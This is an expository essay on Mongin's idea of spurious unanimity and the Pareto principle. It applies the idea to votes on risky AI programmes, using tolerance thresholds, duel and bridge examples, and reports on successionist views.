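# Spurious unanimity when people disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe

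## What it means to accept a gamble on advanced AI

Spurious unanimity is agreement on what to prefer without agreement on the beliefs and values behind the preference. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin used the idea to attack a principle that most economists take for granted, that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. The problem bears on advanced AI because people can back the same policy despite such disagreements. They differ enormously over the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad, and they also differ over how large a chance would be worth taking.

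Suppose a government asks two people, Nora and Felix, to vote on whether a risky AI programme should go ahead. Both vote yes, so their ballots look identical, but their reasons differ. Nora votes yes because she thinks the programme is safe. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and would vote no if she thought it were 10 per cent. Felix thinks the programme is dangerous and puts the chance at 30 per cent. But he is old and ill, he hopes that advanced AI would bring a cure, and he would accept a much higher chance of catastrophe to get one.

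### States, outcomes and acts

Decision theorists' standard way of analysing such answers comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. A *state* is one way the world might be on the points that nobody can settle in advance. An *outcome* is what a person ends up with. An *act* is an option open to the person choosing, and it assigns an outcome to every state. Two states are enough for the AI programme. In one, the programme would end in catastrophe if the government ran it, and in the other it would not. One of the two holds even if the government never runs the programme, so refusing is also an act with an outcome in each state.

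Two kinds of number then describe the person. *Utility* measures how much she values each outcome. *Subjective probability* measures how likely she thinks each state is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subjective expected utility is the rule of ranking acts by utility averaged with one's own probabilities. For an act a and states s₁ to sₖ, with P for probability and U for utility:

EU(a) = P(s₁)·U(a(s₁)) + … + P(sₖ)·U(a(sₖ))

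The person prefers whichever act has the higher total. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms ranks those acts as if by this formula, with a single probability distribution and a utility function (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*). The axioms determine the probabilities uniquely, but the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

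Economists distinguish "risk", where the probabilities are given, as at a roulette wheel, from "uncertainty", where they are not, as at a horse race. Everyone at the roulette wheel uses the same probabilities, whereas people betting on a horse race each use their own, as Savage's theory allows. A gamble on advanced AI involves uncertainty in this sense, with no past cases to consult.

### The tolerance threshold

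The simplest version of the AI gamble has two acts and two states.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | b | −L |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Here b is the utility the person gains if all goes well, and L is the utility she loses in a catastrophe. Both are positive and measured relative to the outcome of refusing, which is assigned the value 0. The zero represents life without the programme, including whatever diseases, wars and other hazards come with it, so it does not imply that refusing is safe.

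Write p for the person's doom estimate, that is, her probability that this course of AI development ends in catastrophe. Going ahead has an expected utility of (1 − p)b − pL, and refusing has 0. She accepts when

(1 − p)b − pL > 0.

Collecting the terms in p gives b > p(b + L), and so

p < b/(b + L).

The right-hand side is her tolerance threshold t, the highest probability of catastrophe at which she would accept the gamble, given what she stands to gain and lose. She is indifferent when p = t.

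Let Nora's gain be 1 and her loss 19. Her threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. At her doom estimate of 1 per cent, going ahead is worth 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.80 to her, so she accepts. At 10 per cent it would be worth 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, and she would refuse. Let Felix's gain be 3 and his loss 2, since he has few years left to lose. His threshold is 3/5, or 60 per cent, and at his doom estimate of 30 per cent going ahead is worth 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. He accepts too. (It does not follow that Felix wants the programme about twice as much as Nora does. Each of them has a separate utility scale, and nothing so far allows a comparison between the two.)

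A person's stakes are b + L, the gap in utility between the good outcome and the catastrophe. Nora's stakes are 20 and Felix's are 5. The value of going ahead is b − p(b + L), so the stakes determine how fast that value falls as the risk rises. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers it by 0.20 for Nora and 0.05 for Felix. The threshold is the share of the stakes that lies above the utility of refusing. Multiplying all of Nora's utilities by ten would therefore multiply her stakes by ten but leave her threshold at 5 per cent.

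A yes therefore carries one piece of information, that p is below t. It leaves open whether p is low or t is high.

The economist Charles Jones (2023) derives a threshold of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He considers a technology that raises growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when it is adopted. He sets the utility of being dead at zero and finds that a planner should adopt the technology whenever the risk is below 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI). A catastrophe would destroy the full value of life without AI, so L equals U(no AI), while b equals U(AI) − U(no AI). Substituting these into b/(b + L) gives Jones's threshold.

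In Jones's results, the cutoff for acceptable risk varies widely even when nobody's estimate of the probability of catastrophe changes. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year and brings no other benefit, the cutoff is 35 per cent when utility rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than that, as measured by a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. The cutoff drops to 4.9 per cent at a coefficient of 2 and to 1.9 per cent at 3. At a coefficient of 2, even immediate infinite consumption raises the cutoff only to 7.1 per cent, because utility in that model has a ceiling. Longer lives make much more difference. If AI also halves the death rate, the 4.9 per cent cutoff rises to 29 per cent. Jones presents these figures as illustrations and not as advice on what risk to run, which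 seems right given how much they depend on one coefficient.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a much higher threshold by counting years of life. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and 1,400 years with it if the launch goes well. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. In the notation above, b is 1,360 and L is 40. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be one third.

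This calculation does not depend on AI being safe. *Full speed ahead!*, a hostile commentary by the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, also notes that Bostrom still holds his older view that AI might well cause human extinction, and that his conclusion rests on the size of the gains. Haggstrom objects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of universal death for a chance of living to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey finding, but it points to a real limit of the model. Bostrom's basic sum values the thousandth year of life as much as the next one, and it counts only people who already exist. Anyone who cares about later generations has a far larger L, and probably a far lower threshold.

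Some people confuse the risk of catastrophe a person would accept with the risk that person estimates. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls having written that his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 0.02. He meant the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, but some readers took it for his estimate of the probability of doom. When he then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, his answer was also around 2 per cent. The two quantities are still different, because the Faust parameter would rise if the answers came to matter more to him, without any change in his estimate.

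### When everyone accepts

So far each person has decided alone, but a government has to decide for everybody. The principle it would most naturally use is the one Mongin attacked, the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The weak version requires society to prefer one option to another whenever every individual strictly prefers it. The strong version also requires society to be indifferent when everyone is indifferent, and to prefer the first option when at least one person strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the second. Suppose Nora's doom estimate were exactly 5 per cent, so that she was indifferent. The weak version would then imply nothing about the programme, while the strong version would require society to share Felix's preference.

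Under the *ex ante* Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one uncertain option to another, given their own probabilities and utilities, society should prefer it too. "Ex ante" means before the uncertainty is resolved.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes the Pareto principle as widely accepted in economics and social choice theory. The principle is appealing because it applies only when everyone prefers the same option, so nobody has to compare Nora's gains with Felix's losses. An official who overruled a unanimous preference would also have to impose something that no member of society wants.

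Mongin traces much of the principle's appeal to similar ideas that are easy to mistake for it. One is democratic sovereignty, the idea that a government should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide. But people's decisions don't always match their preferences, since voters sometimes back a candidate for tactical reasons when they would rather have another. Economists have also appealed to consumer sovereignty, or respect for people's tastes, and Mongin replies that a taste alone gives society no reason to act on it. He takes more seriously the idea that society should choose what makes everyone better off, but he points out that a smoker can prefer to keep smoking when stopping would be better for him.

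What Nora prefers can differ from what is good for her. She prefers the programme because she thinks the risk is 1 per cent. If good evidence put the risk at 20 per cent, going ahead would be a bad prospect for her by her own values, but she would still prefer it until she saw that evidence. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states the ex ante principle in terms of which prospect is at least as good for everyone, not which one everyone prefers. The difference hardly matters when all the probabilities are given, but when people supply their own, an argument that starts from what is good for Nora does not automatically support a rule about what she prefers.

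The *ex post* Pareto principle avoids the difficulty by applying unanimity only to outcomes, once the uncertainty is resolved. If everyone ranks one outcome above another, so should society. Nora and Felix both rank the good outcome first, refusal second and catastrophe last. This ranking doesn't settle whether society should go ahead, because going ahead is better than refusing if things turn out well and worse if they end in catastrophe. To decide, society also needs a probability of catastrophe and some measure of how good or bad the outcomes are, and the ex post principle supplies no probability. Mongin objects that the economists who favour the principle want society to maximise expected utility but do not say where its probabilities should come from.

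The ex ante principle looks more useful here because it yields a verdict, but it does so by giving people's beliefs about the facts the same authority as their values. Mongin and Pivato report this as a classic objection to the principle. Evidence can count against Felix's probability of 30 per cent, but his wish for a cure is neither correct nor incorrect.

None of this causes trouble when everyone has the same beliefs. Harsanyi (1955) proved the central result for that case in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. If society and all its members rank prospects by expected utility, and society respects the Pareto principle, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. With the strong version of the principle, the weights can all be positive.

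Under the theorem, society has its own threshold for accepting the AI gamble. Suppose Nora and Felix share one doom estimate p, and society gives their utilities equal weight on the scales used above. Nora's value for going ahead is 1 − 20p and Felix's is 3 − 5p. The sum is 4 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 16 per cent. Different weights would change that figure, and the theorem does not determine which weights are right. But with positive weights the social threshold lies between Nora's 5 per cent and Felix's 60, so society accepts the gamble at any shared estimate low enough for both of them to accept it.

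That argument depends on people sharing the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that everyone in Harsanyi's framework faces the same lotteries with the same probabilities, so people can differ in their tastes but not in their beliefs. They find this restrictive, observing that everyone wants peace and prosperity and that much political disagreement is about how to achieve them.

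Nora puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and Felix puts it at 30 per cent. Both would accept the gamble if they agreed on her estimate, but if they agreed on his, Nora would refuse and the equal-weight sum would be −3.5. Their actual agreement rests on two different estimates, whereas Harsanyi's theorem assumes a shared one. This leaves open how much weight a government should give their agreement when it knows that their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of thirty.

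## How everyone can prefer a gamble for incompatible reasons

Nora and Felix both hope that the programme does not end in catastrophe. But two people can also agree on a gamble when each hopes for the outcome the other dreads. The standard example is the duel in Gilboa and colleagues' 2004 paper on combining people's beliefs and tastes.

### The duel

Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, though either can still back out. If they fight, one will win and the other will die. Their utilities are as follows.

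| | First man wins | No duel | Second man wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Second man | −5 | 0 | 1 |

Let w be the probability a man gives to his own victory. Fighting is worth w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−5) = 6w − 5 to him, and backing out is worth 0. So he prefers to fight when w is above 5/6, or about 83.3 per cent. (If his own death is the catastrophe, his tolerance threshold is 1/6.) Each man is at least 85 per cent sure he will win, so both turn up. At exactly 85 per cent, the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to each.

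Their two probabilities of winning add up to at least 170 per cent, although only one of them can win. If they instead shared a single probability q that the first man wins, the duel would be worth 6q − 5 to the first man and 6(1 − q) − 5, or 1 − 6q, to the second. The first would fight only if q were above 5/6, and the second only if q were below 1/6. So at any shared belief at least one of them would back out, and between 1/6 and 5/6 both would.

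Adding the two values gives (6q − 5) + (1 − 6q) = −4 for every q, because the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5, whoever wins. A society that gives the two men equal weight therefore ranks the duel below no duel at every shared belief. A society that instead counted the first man's utility ten times as heavily would favour a duel that he was certain to win, since 10 × 1 − 5 is positive. But whatever the weights, the second man would object to that duel if he shared the belief that he would lose.

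Nora and Felix's agreement could survive a shared belief, namely her low estimate, whereas the duellists' agreement could not.

Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, without arguing against the duel itself.

### Raiffa's experts and Mongin's paper

The duel resembles an older example in Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decision Analysis* (1968). A decision maker asks a panel of experts how likely various scenarios are and how desirable the outcomes would be. Raiffa noticed that every expert might prefer one option even though the other has the higher expected utility when the decision maker averages the experts' probabilities and, separately, their utilities. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* gives a version with two people, two states and two options, x and y.

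| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of x (state 1, state 2) | Utility of y (state 1, state 2) | Expected utility of x | Expected utility of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.2 | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Second person | 0.7 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Averages | 0.45 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

The last two figures in the bottom row come from the averaged probabilities and utilities. Both people prefer y, the first because she expects state 2, where y suits her better, and the second because he expects state 1, where y suits him better. Yet x has the higher averaged utility in both states, so it has the higher expected utility whatever the probabilities are. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

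Metschl doubts that the duel and the panel are parallel. Society can form its own view of a duel, but Raiffa's decision maker is assumed to have no opinion beyond what the experts supply. It would be odd for such a person to hire a panel and then reject the one recommendation its members agree on, though the average that replaces it also comes entirely from them.

Mongin named the phenomenon spurious unanimity in a paper for a conference of utilitarian scholars in New Orleans in March 1997. The London School of Economics issued it as a working paper in 2005, and *Economics and Philosophy* published it almost unchanged, online in November 2015 and in print in 2016. By then Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had been using the term for more than a decade, crediting the 1997 version. Some economists already rejected the ex ante Pareto principle when people assign different probabilities. Mongin wanted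 to give a more direct argument for their position and to extend it to choices that involve no uncertainty.

### The bridge between L and T

Mongin's main example is a bridge across a river that separates two countries. L is poor but not miserable, with old handicraft traditions, fairly clean agriculture and a peaceful social life. Its neighbour T has grown rich quickly, with some damage to its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it, so they don't have to consider the cost.

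Everyone in L wants the bridge. One group expects an influx of products, people and techniques from T to end a way of life it considers backward. The other group treasures that way of life and expects it to survive, because it thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen. It expects the bridge to make life a little more convenient for the poor. Mongin holds that this unanimity has no normative weight and that the organisation should not use it to justify funding the bridge.

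He then restates the case in algebra. Let E be an event and c and c′ be two consequences. Act a leads to c if E occurs and to c′ if it does not. Act b does the reverse.

| | E occurs | E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Act a | c | c′ |
| Act b | c′ | c |

Person 1 thinks E more likely than not and prefers c to c′. Person 2 thinks E less likely than not and prefers c′ to c. Write P for a person's probability of E. The expected utilities are

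EU(a) = P·U(c) + (1 − P)·U(c′)

EU(b) = P·U(c′) + (1 − P)·U(c)

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

EU(a) − EU(b) = (2P − 1) × (U(c) − U(c′)).

The first factor depends only on the person's belief and the second only on her tastes. Both factors are positive for person 1 and negative for person 2, so their product is positive for both people. Both therefore prefer a, even though they differ in both beliefs and tastes.

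A numerical example shows how fragile this agreement is. Suppose person 1 puts the probability of E at 70 per cent and person 2 puts it at 20 per cent, and they rank c and c′ in opposite order, each with a utility gap of 1. Act a then beats b by 0.4 for person 1 and by 0.6 for person 2. Both would prefer b if they exchanged beliefs and kept their tastes, and one would prefer a and the other b if they shared any belief other than exactly 50 per cent.

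Mongin calls this the bridge example in algebraic language, but the fit is loose because act b would have to modernise L if T's businessmen stay away, and refusing a bridge would not do that. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) has a voting example that fits better. Some voters want an amendment to pass and believe that more than two-thirds of the electorate agree with them. The rest want it to fail and believe that more than two-thirds of the electorate want that too. Both camps support a rule requiring a two-thirds majority for the amendment to pass, because each expects to win under it. The inverse rule always produces the opposite decision. The two rules are exactly Mongin's acts a and b if E is the event that two-thirds of voters favour the amendment, and c and c′ are the amendment passing and failing.

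### The argument from reasons

These examples make the agreement look suspicious, but they don't explain what is wrong with relying on it. Mongin's explanation starts with an observer who judges on society's behalf. She needs a reason to rank one option above another, and Mongin denies that a bare preference can provide one. Suppose everybody prefers one route for a new motorway around the capital. They may simply like it better, or they may never have considered its effect on the environment. Until the observer knows why they prefer it, she has little basis for ranking it above the alternatives.

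He also requires the observer not to add reasons of her own. A unanimity principle is meant to derive society's judgement from its members, so she may use only their preferences and their reasons for them. The preferences alone cannot support a ranking, so she has to rely on the reasons. For people who maximise expected utility, those reasons are their probabilities and utilities, because expected utility is calculated from nothing else.

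If everyone in L wanted the bridge for the same reasons, the observer could adopt those reasons. But to adopt everyone's actual reasons, she would have to believe both that T will transform the country and that it won't, and to regard the old way of life as both a burden and a treasure. She would need a principle for choosing between the two groups, and a unanimity rule doesn't provide one. Their agreement therefore gives her no reason to favour the bridge.

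It gives her no reason to oppose the bridge either. Mongin says her deliberation has no determinate outcome. She may still come to favour the bridge, but only by accepting one group's reasons, and then the other group's agreement adds no support. Similarly, Nora's and Felix's yes votes could fail to justify the AI programme even if it were worth the risk.

Mongin assumes ideally reflective people who satisfy Savage's axioms and can state their reasons. Without this assumption, a critic could blame the problem on human error, which better education might cure. Mongin attributes it to how people's reasons are distributed across society. Savage's axioms require each duellist's beliefs to be coherent but allow the two men's beliefs to conflict. The argument doesn't require the observer to maximise expected utility, unlike the better-known theorem that, without some form of dictatorship, no consistent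 social ranking can respect every unanimous preference of people who satisfy Savage's axioms.

The most disputable step in Mongin's argument is his claim that a preference is not itself a reason. He recognises that the usual defence of the Pareto principle assumes that what people want should count because they want it. Anyone who believes this can accept everything he says about L and still think the organisation should build the bridge.

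If people's reasons had to match exactly, hardly any agreement would be genuine, because someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent disagrees with someone who puts it at 1.1 per cent. Mongin considers a looser rule, on which unanimity binds the observer if and only if people agree on the *rankings* of probability and utility behind it. Read literally, that rule would count Nora and Felix's agreement as genuine, because they rank the outcomes in the same order and both think catastrophe less likely than not. But Nora would refuse the gamble if she accepted Felix's estimate, so the rule misses the kind of disagreement that matters most to her. Mongin also rejects the rule, but because it would force the observer to accept unanimous judgements of probability. It seems more sensible to ask whether people's reasons differ enough to change somebody's answer.

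### Why such cases are easy to construct

In the algebraic case, the two people had to disagree about whether E was more likely than not. Mongin points out that this requirement is easy to meet in Savage's framework. If two people's probabilities differ even slightly, and they rank some pair of consequences in opposite ways, they will agree spuriously about some pair of acts.

Suppose Hannah puts the chance of a drought next summer at 30 per cent and Omar puts it at 1 per cent. Both probabilities are below one half, so drought itself cannot serve as E. Now suppose there is also a fair wheel with 40 per cent of it marked, and let E be the event that there is a drought, the wheel stops in the marked part, or both. Hannah's probability for E is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58, which is above one half, and Omar's is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.406, which is below it.

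We now need only a conflict in their tastes. Suppose they are going to share a bottle of wine, and Hannah prefers red while Omar prefers white. One plan is to open red if E occurs and white if it doesn't, and the other is the reverse. Both prefer the first plan, Hannah because she expects E and wants red, and Omar because he expects E not to occur and wants white.

The same method works for any two distinct probability distributions. There is always some event that one person considers more probable than the other does. If both probabilities are below one half, we can enlarge the event by adding the same fraction, by both people's estimates, of everything outside it. As that fraction grows, both probabilities rise smoothly towards 1, and the higher one stays ahead until they get there, so at some point only the higher one has passed one half. If both start above one half, we can shrink the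 event instead.

Savage's axioms make the wheel unnecessary. His sixth axiom implies that a person's probabilities are *nonatomic*, meaning that any event with positive probability can be divided into smaller events in any proportion. The construction needs a division that both people agree on. A theorem of Lyapunov, which Gilboa and colleagues use in their 2004 proofs, guarantees that one exists when the probabilities are also countably additive, a standard technical condition.

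It follows that infinitely many pairs of acts produce spurious unanimity, and that it can arise without the wild overconfidence of the two men in the duel. The result doesn't establish how often governments face such a pair, because Savage's theory covers every possible way of attaching outcomes to states, including absurd ones, whereas a government usually chooses from a short list.

A version of the problem can arise even among people who share the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians considering a reform. Both think the probability of one of two possible states lies between 20 and 80 per cent, and each judges one policy at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every probability in that range. The reform gives the first politician 30 and the second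 −70 in that state, and the reverse in the other state. The status quo gives both 0.

Neither politician will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. The first is considering a probability of 80 per cent, at which the reform is worth 24 − 14 = 10 to her. The second is considering 20 per cent, at which it is worth 10 to him. So both withhold that judgement, but they rely on different probabilities from the same range. As with the duel, their gains and losses sum to a negative number whatever happens, here −40. Kurata and Nakamura conclude that respecting such agreements would force society to ignore some people's tastes altogether.

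### Agreement without uncertainty

Mongin thinks spurious unanimity can occur even when everyone knows exactly what will happen. In a second version of the bridge story, the bridge is certain to destroy the traditional way of life in L and to make life more convenient for the poor. A group he calls the cynics wants the tradition destroyed but doesn't want the poor to have the convenience, perhaps because the poor will demand more political power once they are better off. The sentimentalists want the convenience without the loss of tradition. Each group likes its favoured effect more than it dislikes the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin argues that the observer should not endorse their common preference, because she would still have to decide for herself which effects are good and which are bad.

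This argument may rule out too much. Political coalitions often bring together people who want different parts of a package. Metschl cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who both prefer a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion to no plan at all. Neither is mistaken about the plan, and neither will regret the agreement when they see its effects. If their agreement counts for nothing because their reasons differ, then ordinary compromise would seem to count for nothing too, as would ordinary trade, where the buyer wants the goods and the seller wants the money.

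A defender of Mongin could reply that differing reasons do no harm unless they are incompatible. When a baker sells a loaf, an observer can accept both that the customer is better off with the bread and that the baker is better off with the money, but she cannot accept both that T's businessmen will probably arrive and that they probably won't. The disagreement between the cynics and the sentimentalists can be read either way. If their attitudes to tradition are like tastes in food, the observer can respect both and approve the bridge. If each group is making a claim about what is good for L, at least one of them is wrong, and Mongin's argument applies. Mongin reads the disagreement the second way, but the story is consistent with both readings. His argument is therefore much stronger for conflicts of belief than for conflicts of value.

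### Apples, bananas and the price of oil

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make this distinction using two mathematically identical trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples. They swap so that Alice has two apples and Bob has two bananas, and each prefers the result.

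Ann and Bill each have a dollar and care only about their expected amount of money. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will take both dollars if the price is above $100 and that Bill will take them otherwise. Each now expects $2 × 2/3, or about $1.33, instead of a certain $1.

Alice and Ann maximise (2/3)x₁ + (1/3)x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts a person gets of the first and second goods. Bob and Bill maximise (1/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂. For Alice and Bob the goods are apples and bananas, and for Ann and Bill they are dollars if oil is expensive and dollars if it is cheap. An economist who saw only the formulas could not tell the two trades apart, and both are improvements by the ordinary Pareto principle.

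But if Ann and Bill share a probability q of a high price, her expected gain is 2q − 1 and his is 1 − 2q. These sum to zero, so one can gain only what the other loses. If the broker charges a fee, at least one of them expects to lose, whatever q is. Alice and Bob, by contrast, could give up a little fruit as a fee and both still be better off.

Gilboa and colleagues sharpen the contrast by taking both examples to the extreme. If Alice has no use for bananas and Bob has none for apples, their swap makes even more sense. If Ann is certain that oil will be expensive and Bill is certain that it will be cheap, the price in a year will prove one of them wrong. Gilboa and colleagues also quote the economist Robert Aumann, who observed that people may well ask an expert for advice about probabilities but not about what their own tastes should be. They note that the economist Joseph Stiglitz had already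 discussed the contrast in 1989, when he argued that a tax on financial trades might do little harm even if it discouraged some of them.

In practice, tastes and beliefs can be hard to separate. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, point out that if one person prefers apples because she thinks they are healthier, and the other prefers bananas for the same reason, even the fruit swap depends on a disagreement about facts. They also imagine a woman who sells a ring for $100. If the buyer finds it beautiful, the sale raises no difficulty. But if he buys it because he believes it will let him foresee the future, and she sells it because she believes it won't, the sale depends on one of them being wrong.

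The finance scholar Darrell Duffie rejects the distinction at its root. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, argues that probabilities and utilities are both "reflections of personal taste", and asks why society should accept trade that comes from one and object to trade that comes from the other. He supports this with a mathematical point. Suppose Bill agreed with Ann that the chance of dear oil was 2/3, but a dollar was worth four times as much to him when oil was cheap. He would make exactly the same choices as the Bill who puts the chance at 1/3. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether two people disagree about the facts. (Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only on the assumption that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it arrives.)

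This is a serious obstacle for a regulator who can see only trades, but it doesn't make the distinction meaningless. If Bill works on an oil rig, he might need money most when the price falls and he loses his job. His deal with Ann would then be insurance, and both would gain from it even if they agreed on a probability of 2/3. If Bill instead has a steady income and a different forecast from Ann's, he is merely betting. Gilboa and colleagues add that there is evidence of what people believe besides their choices. Someone who plans to retire to Greenland in twenty years can ask a climate scientist how warm it will be, and the answer is useful because it reflects more than the scientist's tastes.

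## Which disagreements about AI catastrophe create the problem

Many disagreements about AI catastrophe don't make a unanimous vote spurious. The definitions of doom estimate, tolerance threshold and stakes are enough to show which ones do. The problem arises when people differ in both beliefs and values, because the two differences can cancel out. Kurata and Nakamura trace the impossibility theorems about combining preferences under ambiguity, where people lack precise probabilities, to this double disagreement. People with different values may want opposite outcomes, as the duellists did, or they may dread the same catastrophe and differ only in how much they stand to gain and lose.

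### Same values, different doom estimates

Suppose the three members of a committee have the same to gain and lose from an AI programme, so they share a tolerance threshold of 5 per cent. They disagree only about the chance of catastrophe, which they put at 0.1, 1 and 4 per cent, and all three accept the programme. Although their estimates differ by a factor of forty, any weighted average of them is below 5 per cent, so a government that averages them will accept it too. If all three estimates were above 5 per cent, the committee and the government would both refuse.

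The members can't all be right about the risk, but the decision doesn't depend on which of them is. Accordingly, Gilboa and colleagues (2004) find the Pareto principle more convincing when people share tastes, and also when they share beliefs.

Averaging can still go wrong if people know different things. Suppose two engineers with the same 5 per cent threshold each know of a different flaw in the system, and each flaw has an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Both engineers put the risk at 3 per cent, so the average is also 3 per cent and both accept. Someone who knew about both flaws would put the risk at 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9 per cent, and refuse. Mongin points out more generally that private information of this kind can give an observer good reason to reject even a unanimous judgement of probability. This problem is different from spurious unanimity, and the engineers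 could solve it by sharing what they know.

Differences in values can also be harmless. In their 2014 paper, Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, a computer scientist with an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts the chance at 30 per cent, but he cares only about the expected return, so he provides the $1 million in exchange for half the profit.

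Barry could gain 5 or lose 1, so he would accept any chance of failure below 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Agnes risks nothing under the deal, so she would accept any chance of failure below 100 per cent. Both would therefore sign whether the chance of failure was 10 per cent, as she estimates, or 70 per cent, as he does.

Likewise, in the AI case, if the highest doom estimate in a group is below the lowest tolerance threshold, everyone would accept the programme on any member's estimate or any compromise between the estimates. Nora and Felix don't meet this condition, because Felix's estimate of 30 per cent is far above Nora's threshold of 5 per cent.

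### When one side's disaster is the other's success

*Philippe Mongin*, an article about Mongin's career, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Two rival blocs could, in the same way, agree to race to build advanced AI instead of choosing a treaty that both would keep.

Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a bloc, losing is worth −1 and the treaty is worth 0, while a catastrophe would cost each bloc 5. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent. Each also believes that, if there is no catastrophe, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The race is then worth

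0.95 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.05 × 5 = 0.57 − 0.25 = 0.32

to each of them, so both prefer it to the treaty. But if they shared a belief about who would win, one bloc's expected gain from victory would be the other's expected loss, and both would still face the catastrophe. Their values for the race would add up to −0.05 × 10 = −0.5, so at least one bloc would want the treaty.

These blocs have identical doom estimates. An observer who asked them only about the chance of catastrophe would conclude that they agreed about the facts, and would miss the disagreement that makes them race. (The example covers only races that both sides prefer to a treaty. If each would rather stop, and races only because it expects the other to, then they are unanimous against the race.)

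A closer parallel to Mongin's bridge involves two people who disagree about whether humanity should stay in charge. One, a humanist, wants humans to keep control and expects that they will. The other, a successionist, expects AI to replace humanity and welcomes this. Refusing the programme is worth 0 to both.

| | Humans keep control | AI replaces humanity | Estimated chance of replacement | Value of going ahead |
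|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanist | 1 | −9 | 5% | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 |
| Successionist | −2 | 2 | 90% | 1.80 − 0.20 = 1.60 |

Both back the programme. But if they had to agree on the probability of catastrophe, the humanist would back it only if that probability were below 10 per cent, and the successionist only if it were above 50. A survey might wrongly record the successionist as someone with a very high doom estimate and, like Felix, a high tolerance for risk. Felix would turn against the programme if his estimate rose far enough, whereas the successionist would want it more.

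Both views have adherents. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview with Patel, the computer scientist said it was inevitable that power would pass to AI or to humans augmented by it. He reasoned that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to think positively about this succession. His talk abstract, *The future of AI*, calls for embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

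Sutton told Patel that some versions of succession would be bad and that change should be voluntary. But when an essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

Others go further. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter article, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The organiser, Dan Faggella, argued that humanity might not be the best carrier of consciousness. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI could be "just a tool for us", and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country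 where most people disagreed with Carson.

*Why I am not a successionist* combines views in the same way as the humanist. Its author thinks the existential risk from AI is low in absolute terms and rejects the idea that people should choose an AI successor over their own descendants, even if the AI would be morally better by some measure.

None of this shows that humanists and successionists jointly support a particular AI programme. Successionists also seem to be a small minority. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that even in San Francisco, where many people put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, most people want humanity to survive.

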